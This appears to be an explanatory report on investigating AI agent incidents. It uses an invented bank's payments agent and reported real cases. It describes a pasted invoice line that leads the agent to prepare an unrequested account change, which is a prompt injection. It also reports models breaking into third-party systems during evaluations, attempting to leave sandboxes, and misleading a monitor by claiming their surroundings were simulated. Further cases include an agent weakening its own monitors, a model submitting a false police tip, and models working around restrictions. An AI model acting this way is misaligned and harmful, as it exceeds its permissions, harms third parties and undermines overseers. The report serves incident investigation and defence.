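| Instructions | The bank's standing instructions, in full; the customer's typed question, in full; 140 words of pasted text, in full and marked as pasted, including the line about updating the account number |
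| Tools and permissions | Could read past payments and propose changes to payees, addresses and transfer limits; could not apply a change without confirmation |
| Sequence of actions | Read the pasted text; searched past payments; found the plumber among the saved payees; prepared a new account number; opened the confirmation screen; received the cancellation; answered the question |
| User context | Customer checking an invoice before paying it, on the mobile app |
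| Safeguard that acted | Confirmation step: the customer cancelled after 11 seconds. No automatic check had flagged the change |
| Exposure at the time | About 67,000 sessions that day and 1.27 million since release, all on this version; sessions with pasted text: not counted |
| Time of event | Day 19, 14:06 |
| Time of discovery | Day 22, 09:30, during a review of cancelled changes |

The version has three parts because the bank or its supplier can change each one separately. The permissions are those in force at that moment, as Infosecurity Magazine recommends, because an agent's access may have changed since release. The sequence of actions has to include the change that never took effect, because a log of completed actions alone would omit most near misses. Under the October guidance, operators should likewise preserve rejected actions and tool calls.

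The record needs both the time the incident occurred and the time it was discovered, because the gap between them measures how well detection works and because legal reporting deadlines may run from discovery. Writing "not counted" under exposure is better than leaving it blank, because it shows the next reader that the bank does not yet know how often this happens per session with pasted text, and that somebody should start counting.

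Without the pasted text, the record would describe only a payee change that a customer cancelled after 11 seconds, which could have been a change of mind. A reviewer would close the case, the month's total would fall from 36 to 35, and nobody would look for other customers who had pasted text from the same app. Staff could recover a missing version number from the release history and a missing time from the account software, but they have no other source for the pasted text.

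Classifying the event requires the same text. The app's suggestion was not malicious, so under the agencies' definitions this may be a control near miss. If a fraudster had forged the plumber's invoice and planted a line in it, the logged actions could have been identical, but the event would have fallen outside the definition.

### Keeping the evidence intact

Replaying the session later is a poor substitute for a full record, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent mistakes this kind of pasted text for a request 1 time in 50, there is an 82% chance that ten replays would all look normal, and an engineer might conclude that the customer had pressed the wrong button. A hundred replays would have an 87% chance of reproducing the mistake at least once, but only if the bank could still run the same version.

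Keeping that version is easier for a developer than for its customers. Under the October guidance, as summarized by the National Law Review, operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), intermediate training checkpoints and the software environment, as far as the investigation requires. The bank uses another company's model, so it has no weights to preserve. It can insist on a fixed version and a contract that requires the supplier to keep that version available after an event. Participants in NIST's workshop also called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

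The records need protection from the agent. The guidance calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach. TechRadar's author notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim that needs checking. It is sensible to treat the agent's written reasoning the same way. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat was clear from its chain of thought, but also evidence that penalising such thoughts in training can lead models to hide the behaviour. The bank should keep the reasoning as a clue and rely on the account software's log to establish what the agent did.

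People can also alter logs. A common defence is to store a digital fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who edits an old entry has to recalculate every later fingerprint, so an auditor who holds a copy of the latest one from before the edit can detect the change.

All this evidence contains personal data. The pasted text is the part of the record that the bank needs most, but it is also the most sensitive. It includes the plumber's name and account number, which the plumber never agreed to let the bank's engineers read. Data protection laws such as the European Union's require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Privacy rules hampered one investigation at Anthropic, where engineers could read only some of the conversations affected by the company's server faults.

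Deleting everything quickly would be risky because discovery can be slow. If the bank erased its sessions after 30 days and a fault took 72 days to surface, as the false police tip did, the evidence would already have been gone for six weeks. According to a TechRadar article, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

The bank might keep sessions for six months if the agent proposed an account change, delete the others much sooner, and suspend deletion for any session that somebody flags. It can also replace names and account numbers with codes and let only a few people look up the originals. But this masking can hide evidence, such as a single wrong digit in an account number, so the software should compare the numbers before masking them and save the result.

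Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. This is sound advice, because nobody can restore a deleted session afterwards. Detailed official guidance may take a while. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide.

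### Why people report near misses or keep silent

Some near misses don't appear in any log. An engineer may notice just before release that the new instructions for the bank's agent are wrong. A call-centre worker may tell a customer not to worry about a strange confirmation screen, then realise an hour later that it was a cause for concern. Describing such events is often riskiest for the people who know most about them.

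American aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the near miss to United, which warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

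The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and removes names and other identifying details before sharing them.

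Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so NASA's analysts can phone the person who wrote one and ask questions before they remove the name. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except where there was an accident or a crime. Pilots also have an incentive to report their own mistakes, because a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

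The scheme has collected more than a million reports. Its history suggests that fear of punishment keeps people silent and that a neutral recipient encourages reporting. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the scheme moved to NASA when the whole industry was paying more attention to near misses. The incentives also affect what gets reported, because somebody who has broken a rule has a stronger reason to file than somebody who has only seen something odd. Kumar and colleagues note the scheme's warning that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

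The invented bank could copy the main features on a small scale. Reports would go to a safety team outside the reporter's chain of command, which would remove names before anyone else read them. The bank could promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes that they report within ten days. It couldn't promise protection from its regulator's penalties, whereas the FAA can promise protection from its own. Telling staff what changed because of their reports would also help, since people soon stop reporting when nothing seems to change.

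Legal caution may work against such a scheme. The October guidance encourages companies to share information about near misses, but the National Law Review notes that it doesn't address legal privilege, the protection that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The Review suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may be prudent for a company that expects to be sued, but a near-miss report that only lawyers can read does little to help engineers find the cause.

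## Finding the cause and how far the problem extends

Engineers at the invented bank start with the near miss from day 19, in which a customer pasted a summary of a plumber's invoice into the chat and the agent prepared a change to the plumber's account number. They put the entries from the chat, the account software and the release history in time order and look for the point where things went wrong. The agent was right to read the text and search past payments, but wrong to prepare the change. The engineers also discover from the logs that the chat software records which text a customer has pasted but sends everything to the language model as one message, without labels.

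Based on the reconstruction, the pasted text is the most likely cause of the mistake. The engineers have to run the session again to test this.

### Rerunning the session

The reruns use a copy of the account software, so they don't change any real payee. The engineers repeat each version of the session 1,000 times because the model's output varies, and they change one condition at a time. The bank and these results are invented.

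| What the engineers changed | Wrong changes proposed in 1,000 reruns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Removed all the pasted text | 0 |
| Removed only the line about the account number | 0 |
| Used a different customer and payee | 22 |
| Used the previous revision of the bank's instructions | 19 |
| Labelled the pasted text as coming from somewhere else | 3 |

The agent makes the mistake in 1 rerun in 50, or about 20 times in 1,000. With the line removed, it never made the mistake in 1,000 reruns. The chance of that would have been about 2 in a billion if the line had no effect, so the line matters. The customer, the payee and the last revision of the instructions don't seem to matter, because differences of four or five from a count of 20 often arise by chance.

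Changing one condition at a time shows which conditions are necessary for the mistake, but people don't always call a necessary condition the cause. The count would also have fallen to zero if the engineers had removed the agent's permission to propose payee changes, but the bank had granted that permission on purpose.

The line about the account number triggered the mistake in this session. The underlying cause is that the model receives the customer's words and other people's words with nothing to distinguish them. Labelling the pasted text cut the mistakes from 20 to 3, which supports this explanation but also suggests that it is incomplete. The bank did not know about the problem because its simulated customers typed every message themselves, so the tests never contained anyone else's text.

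The same problem might recur when a customer pastes in an email, and a warning about the app that summarised the invoice would not cover that case. The bank might still prefer to end its investigation at the trigger, because another company makes the app and warning customers about it would cost little.

### Extent of condition and extent of cause

After an incident, investigators should look for what the nuclear industry calls the extent of condition and the extent of cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection procedures define the extent of condition as how far the same faulty condition exists in a plant's other equipment, processes or human performance. The extent of cause is how far the root cause has affected those other areas.

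Suppose a valve sticks because a technician used the wrong grease, having confused two greases that the storeroom labels almost identically. Investigators determine the extent of condition by checking other valves for the wrong grease. To determine the extent of cause, they look for other mistakes that the storeroom's labels have led to, such as a pump fitted with the wrong seal, which they would miss if they checked only for grease.

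At the invented bank, the record of the plumber's session listed the number of sessions with pasted text as "not counted". A search of the month's logs now finds pasted text in 20,000 of the 2 million sessions, or 1%. Of the 36 known wrong changes, 30 happened in those sessions. That is about one wrong change per 670 sessions with pasted text, compared with one per 330,000 sessions without it. The bank has to do this search soon, because it plans to delete sessions with no proposed change early, and most of the 20,000 are of that kind.

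Staff then read 500 of the 20,000 sessions, chosen at random, and find that 40 contain a line that could be mistaken for a request to change the account. If that share is typical, there were about 1,600 such sessions in the month. At 1 mistake in 50, they would have produced about 32 wrong changes, close to the 30 the bank knows about. This is weak evidence that the bank detects most wrong changes, though the agent may obey some lines far more often than others. The remaining six wrong changes need a separate investigation.

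The same condition may exist in the bank's website chat or its service for business customers, so the engineers search those logs too. The extent of cause is wider because the agent also reads payment references, which are written by whoever sent the money and also reach the model without labels. Searching for pasted text will not find them.

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

Anthropic's investigations in 2026 followed much the same steps on a far larger scale. They began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up organisation's computers and retrieve hidden text. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

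On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

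The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to search the records, to save time, and that the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and then tried to abandon it, but the command for ending the task did not work. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways in and got into a third party's machine.

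Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Checking that a filter finds the known cases again is sensible, but it is a weak test here because the same supplier built all four exercises. A filter that looks for internet access would probably miss a model that did damage inside the company's own network. The bank could run a stricter test by planting varied examples in a copy of its logs and counting how many the filter finds.

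The closer review may also have a weakness. Anthropic tested another of its monitors, also a Claude model, on the records of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the prompts, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The September search did find this incident, so the model's claims did not mislead its reviewer in that case. Running such a search twice, once with the model's written reasoning and once without, would still be prudent.

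A fault that disables a safeguard can also disable the logging that would reveal it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging there. A search of flagged conversations would have found nothing, so anyone looking for the gap later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

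### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had left an internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' conduct.

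That explanation was correct but incomplete. None of the incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed as intended. The explanation was also convenient, because a company can close a connection in an afternoon, whereas a fault in the models raises questions about products people already use.

By 31 August the account had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning (called "biased reasoning" in the September report), in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, and it listed questions it could not yet answer, such as whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems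 were real.

To answer these questions, researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model could see, and had it continue from there many times. A second model judged whether the first model took the harmful action again.

If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought everything was simulated, signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. In one experiment, researchers added such signs just before the model committed to a harmful plan. Its reasoning then mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from carrying out the plan by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

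Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly identified about 1% as such in its reasoning. It could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on a task.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead assumed that it had permission and did not check. It had already identified the target as a real company in its reasoning, so more evidence of this made little difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with the extra evidence. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. The same open connection had exposed different faults in the two models, and explaining both cases as "the model thought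 it was a simulation" would have missed the fault in Opus 4.7.

The reruns also cast doubt on one of July's more hopeful observations. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may have stopped later in some of the other reruns, but its decision to stop in the original run looks largely like luck.

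The position of an instruction also mattered. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The invented bank gives its agent standing instructions at the start of every session, so its engineers should also try the same instructions later in the conversation.

Anthropic says it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It had trained two versions of the model and chosen the one without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained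 it with a broader set of exercises of this kind. The copy averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final model. The experiment shows that this training helps, but it doesn't show that the few exercises Anthropic left out would have prevented the incident.

### Comparing other models

Finding how far a problem extends includes testing other versions of the system. Anthropic built simulated scenarios based on the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. One, which was run 150 times, was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The other gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

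| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise, both did worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

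The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, in every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed in the hacking exercise, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake, and a model that is reckless in a simulation it has recognised may behave differently elsewhere. However, Mythos 5 had also been reckless on the real internet after wrongly concluding that something about the situation was fake.

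Results also depended on which incident the researchers replayed. Opus 5 declined to continue in every rerun from the decisive point of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost always continued from the decisive point of the research model's incident. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns on all three transcripts. A bank that replayed only the plumber's session could similarly be misled about how its model would act in other cases.

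These comparisons help settle how far the evaluations, rather than the models, were to blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes from the shared supplier that the incidents were a problem in the supply of evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". The common set-up explains why the incidents occurred together, but not why one model almost never went ahead at a point where another usually did.

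### Beyond the cybersecurity tests

In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases from a wider range of evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

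Search Engine Journal reports that an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. It also reports that in another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. This mistake is relevant to any safety case that relies on a confirmation step.

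Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police the false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the police form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. According to the police, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told them the following week.

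The July review could not have found this tip, because it was a search for cybersecurity exercises with an internet connection that should have been closed, and Haiku 4.5 was on the public web as part of its task. The much larger September search was for incidents at least as serious as the four known ones, so the October cases do not contradict its result, but they show how much a severity threshold can leave out.

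Most of the October cases share a cause with the earlier incidents. Anthropic calls it persistence, meaning that a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction when it should stop. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as did the January incident. The nuclear industry would call this extent of cause, because the same tendency appeared where the faulty internet connection was absent. Persistence explains the false tip less well, since nothing had blocked the model and Anthropic thinks it was producing example content without trying to deceive anyone. Gaps in the model's instructions seem a better explanation.

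The full extent is still uncertain. Anthropic plans to disclose further cases as it scans more transcripts, including those of its own staff.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic is the only source for the size of the searches and the rerun percentages. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can examine the evidence behind its most serious finding. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. This access matters because Anthropic has already had to correct its own account. A day after publishing the September report, it withdrew a statement that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, because the model had got into only one.

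The Philadelphia police made the clearest outside check. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that officers found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. That supports the claim of minimal impact in this case, though the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A White House statement in the same article says that the activity has ceased, but cites what Anthropic told officials. Anthropic has not named most of the other organisations, partly at their request, so the public cannot compare its account with their records.

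## Finding which claims in the safety case an incident affects

The engineers at the invented bank now know that 30 of the month's 36 wrong changes came from sessions with pasted text. The bank's authorisation depends on its safety case, so they next have to find every part of the case that the month's events cast doubt on. Some parts will turn out to be false, while the bank will no longer have good grounds for believing others, even if they may still be true.

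### From the hazard log to the top claim

The engineers start with the hazard log, where the entry for unrequested account changes lists the confirmation step as the safeguard. They then look up where the safety case relies on that step. They find a sub-claim that the step stops 99% of wrong changes, and this sub-claim supports the top claim.

They then check the record of each event against the assumptions in the case. In the near miss with the plumber's invoice on day 19, the confirmation step worked, but the event contradicts the assumption that simulated customers behave like real ones, because simulated customers never pasted anything. A reviewer who looked only at the safeguard would have recorded the near miss as a success and missed this contradiction. It affects the top claim, which relies on evidence from the 300,000 simulated sessions, and that evidence depends on the assumption.

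Authors often leave assumptions unstated, which makes them hard to trace and can lead to false confidence, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). The bank wrote down its assumption that simulated customers resembled real ones, but not its assumption that all the text in a session would be the customer's own. The engineers should add the missing assumption to the case and then mark it false, so that later readers can see what the tests depended on.

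One event can also affect claims unrelated to the harm it nearly caused. If the bank used the same simulated sessions to argue that the agent never shows one customer another customer's balance, it now has to doubt that claim too, even though no balance has leaked. It also has to doubt claims in the safety case for its business service if they rely on the same test results.

### Three kinds of defeater

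Defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, come in three kinds, depending on which part of the argument they attack. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from the evidence to the claim, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), however, use only the first two names in *Assurance 2.0* and count weak evidence as undercutting.

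The confirmation step's 83% stopping rate is a rebutting defeater for the bank's sub-claim. If the step stopped 99% of changes, and each change were independent of the others, the chance of six or more of the 36 getting through would be less than 2 in a million. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the bank should treat the sub-claim as false.

The pasted text is an undercutting defeater. The simulated sessions took place, and the bank counted their results correctly, but "no unauthorised changes in the simulator" does not support "few unauthorised changes among customers", because 1% of real sessions contain a kind of text that the tests never included.

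Bloomfield and Rushby recommend testing such a step by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One formula they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is (P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)), where e is the evidence and c the claim. A result near 1 means the evidence strongly favours the claim, while 0 means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

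Suppose the true rate in sessions without pasted text is either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. A clean run of 300,000 sessions has a 74% chance at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one, which gives 0.87. The simulations are good evidence about customers who type everything themselves. With pasted text, the chance of a clean run is the same whether the agent handles such text well or badly, because the tests contained none, and the formula gives 0. (Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers like these.)

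The undermining defeater is that the bank's newest evidence, the live record, may be missing some unauthorised changes. The record shows six in 2 million sessions, which is well inside the limit, so a manager might want to use it in place of the simulations. But the missing events are more likely to be changes that took effect, because cancellations are logged, while a customer who confirms a change without reading it may not notice for months. Another 14 would bring the total to 20 and put the top claim outside its limit. The engineers estimated earlier that pasted text should have produced about 32 wrong changes, and they knew of 30. That is some evidence that few are missing, but it covers only pasted text. The bank could check further by phoning a random sample of customers whose payees changed and asking whether they had wanted the change.

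### Unsupported is different from false

Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, has a strict procedure for handling doubts. Its standard for accepting a claim is "indefeasibility", meaning that the people who wrote the safety case have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Small doubts may stay in the case if someone has examined and accepted each one.

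*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record the process. Anyone who is uneasy about part of a case attaches a doubt to it, even one as vague as "something is missing here". Investigators then sharpen the doubt into a specific defeater and build a small argument for or against it. If they refute the defeater, the original case stands and they keep their reasoning as a note for anyone who later has the same worry. If they confirm it, the case and perhaps the system must change, unless the flaw is insignificant and can be accepted as a residual risk.

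Each claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. At the bank, the month's results make the 99% sub-claim false. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, a claim that depends on a false sub-claim becomes unsupported, so the top claim is now unsupported rather than false. The bank had argued that unauthorised changes are rare if the confirmation step stops 99% of wrong changes and certain other things hold. Even though the first condition failed, unauthorised changes may still be rare for another reason, such as an agent that seldom proposes a wrong change.

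That fits the bank's figures, in which the observed rate of unauthorised changes is still about a third of the limit. But the bank can no longer use the top claim to justify the authorisation, because the claim is unsupported.

The rules are harder to use once a system is in service. Even an uninvestigated doubt makes the affected claim unsupported, and the effect passes up to the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues expect doubts to be temporary, arising while developers write a case or assessors explore it. A bank with 2 million sessions a month will nearly always have unresolved doubts, so it needs to decide which to investigate first.

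In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to prove correct, how much they would damage the logic of the case, how much they would reduce confidence in the top claim, and how much work they would take to resolve. The bank would start with pasted text, because it causes most of the wrong changes and engineers can reproduce the fault.

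Putting numbers on confidence is more difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Although the fragment had only seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in its main claim (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and they doubt that developers can often reach such levels. For a calculation of this kind, the bank would need the probability that its 99% sub-claim is true, which is now close to zero. Using the 83% would be a mistake, because that is how often customers stopped a wrong change.

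Such calculations can also make a bad revision look like an improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that removing a sub-claim together with its evidence raises the calculated confidence in the top claim, because there is one less thing to be unsure of. The bank could therefore raise its calculated confidence by deleting the confirmation step from its safety case. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby check that the logic is sound before they calculate anything, and they use the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument.

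### Recording a defeater on a card

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, organised around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The invented bank's card for pasted text might look like this.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata: ID, tag, type, version, date, status | D-07; pasted text; undercutting; version 2; day 34; open |
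| What: affected part, description, source | The step from the 300,000 simulated sessions to the top claim. Simulated customers typed every message, but 1% of real sessions contain pasted text. Source: near miss on day 19 and a search of the logs |
| Why: rationale, assumptions, severity | 30 of 36 known wrong changes came from sessions with pasted text. Assumes that the search found all such sessions. Severity: high |
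| Who: people's expertise, automated tools | Two software engineers and a fraud analyst; a log-search script. Nobody who studies how people read screens |
| When: trigger, frequency, phase | A pasted line resembles a request; about 1 wrong change per 670 sessions with pasted text; in service |
| Where: component, operating context | Chat software that sends typed and pasted text to the model as one message; customer chat. Search of the business service still under way |
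| How: mitigation and monitoring, reliability, limitations, residual risk | Label pasted text and count the sessions that contain it. In reruns of one session, labels cut mistakes from 20 to 3 in 1,000. Not tried on other sessions; payment references still have no labels. Some mistakes will continue to reach customers |
| Comments | One engineer thinks the bank should block account changes in these sessions until the labels are ready |

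The bank relies on customers to catch whatever the labels miss, but the "who" entry shows that nobody with relevant expertise has looked at why six of them did not. The comment preserves a disagreement that a tidier record would have left out.

Gohar and colleagues based the form on 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, which they drew from 46 papers. They evaluated it by filling in one card for a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft and another for a circuit made of DNA, and they have published 12 more cards covering seven systems. The examples show that the form suits very different technologies. But the researchers did not run a user study, so there is no evidence yet that people who use the cards find more defeaters or make better decisions than people with a plain list. In the drone example, the affected claim is numbered C3.2 on the card but G1.2 in the accompanying text.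 If a card at the bank had an error like that, an engineer could check the wrong claim.

The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company fills in many cards about minor problems and leaves out the serious ones. A reviewer could compare the cards with the hazard log to see whether any frequent event has no card.

### Choosing measurements that test a claim

The bank found its defeaters by working backwards from events. It could have found some of them sooner by deciding before release which measurements would count against each claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for developers to do this with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led its drafting, says these indicators differ from ordinary performance statistics because they are tied to the safety case. Crossing an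 indicator's threshold puts a claim in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its self-driving cars almost always leave at least a metre when they overtake a cyclist. The carmaker can test that claim directly by counting how often its cars pass closer than that. The number of miles driven without a collision is a much weaker test, because a car can pass too close many times before it hits anyone.

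Under UL 4600, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this gives the people who write the case considerable latitude. Indicators limit that latitude somewhat, because writers who have committed to a threshold can't easily reinterpret the claim when the results are bad.

| The invented bank's indicator | What it tests | Threshold | First month |
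|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes per session | Top claim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 333,000, within the threshold |
| Share of wrong changes that customers stop | Sub-claim about the confirmation step | At least 99% | 83%, breached |
| Share of sessions with pasted text | Assumption that the tests resemble real use | 0%, as in the tests | 1%, breached |

The indicator for pasted text would have raised an alarm on the first day, even if no wrong change had occurred. Once the tests include such text, the bank will need a new threshold. If pasted text appeared in 3.8% of sessions, then at the first month's rates the agent would propose about 120 wrong changes in 2 million sessions. Of these, 20 would take effect, which is the limit in the top claim. An alarm at 2% would give the bank time to act.

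### Updating the risk assessment: the taxiing aircraft

Engineers can tell from a crossed threshold which claim to doubt, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) try to calculate the change in risk as well. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway on the ground, using a neural network to estimate its position from sensor images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real aircraft.

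One safeguard in the example switches off the neural network's guidance when that guidance becomes unreliable, for instance when something covers the runway markings. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the first estimate of its reliability is 75%. Denney and Pai set a threshold of two failures in ten taxi operations.

They then imagine that operators, wanting aircraft to clear the runway faster, let an aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten operations, the safeguard fails four times by its original definition. Keeping that definition is essential because, if the engineers had loosened it to match the new practice, some of those failures might not have been counted.

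To update the estimate, Denney and Pai use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new results. With the distributions they choose, it comes down to adding the new results to the old ones:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 71%

They also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Putting both figures into their model of how accidents happen raises the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations, which is about 1.49 times the approved level. The official risk category is still "low", so an operator who watched only the category would see no change.

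In the last step of the example, operators delay the emergency brakes as well. The probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and above the target, although perhaps no aircraft has yet left a runway. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift". Each relaxation seems harmless because nothing goes wrong, so it is hard to see how much of the safety margin has gone.

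The bank should avoid a weakness in their arithmetic. They count every operation without a failed switch-off as a success for the safeguard, even if the neural network never needed switching off. If the safeguard was needed only in the four operations where it failed, its updated reliability would be 24 out of 36, or 67%. At the bank, the same method would credit the confirmation step with 1,999,994 successes in 2 million sessions.

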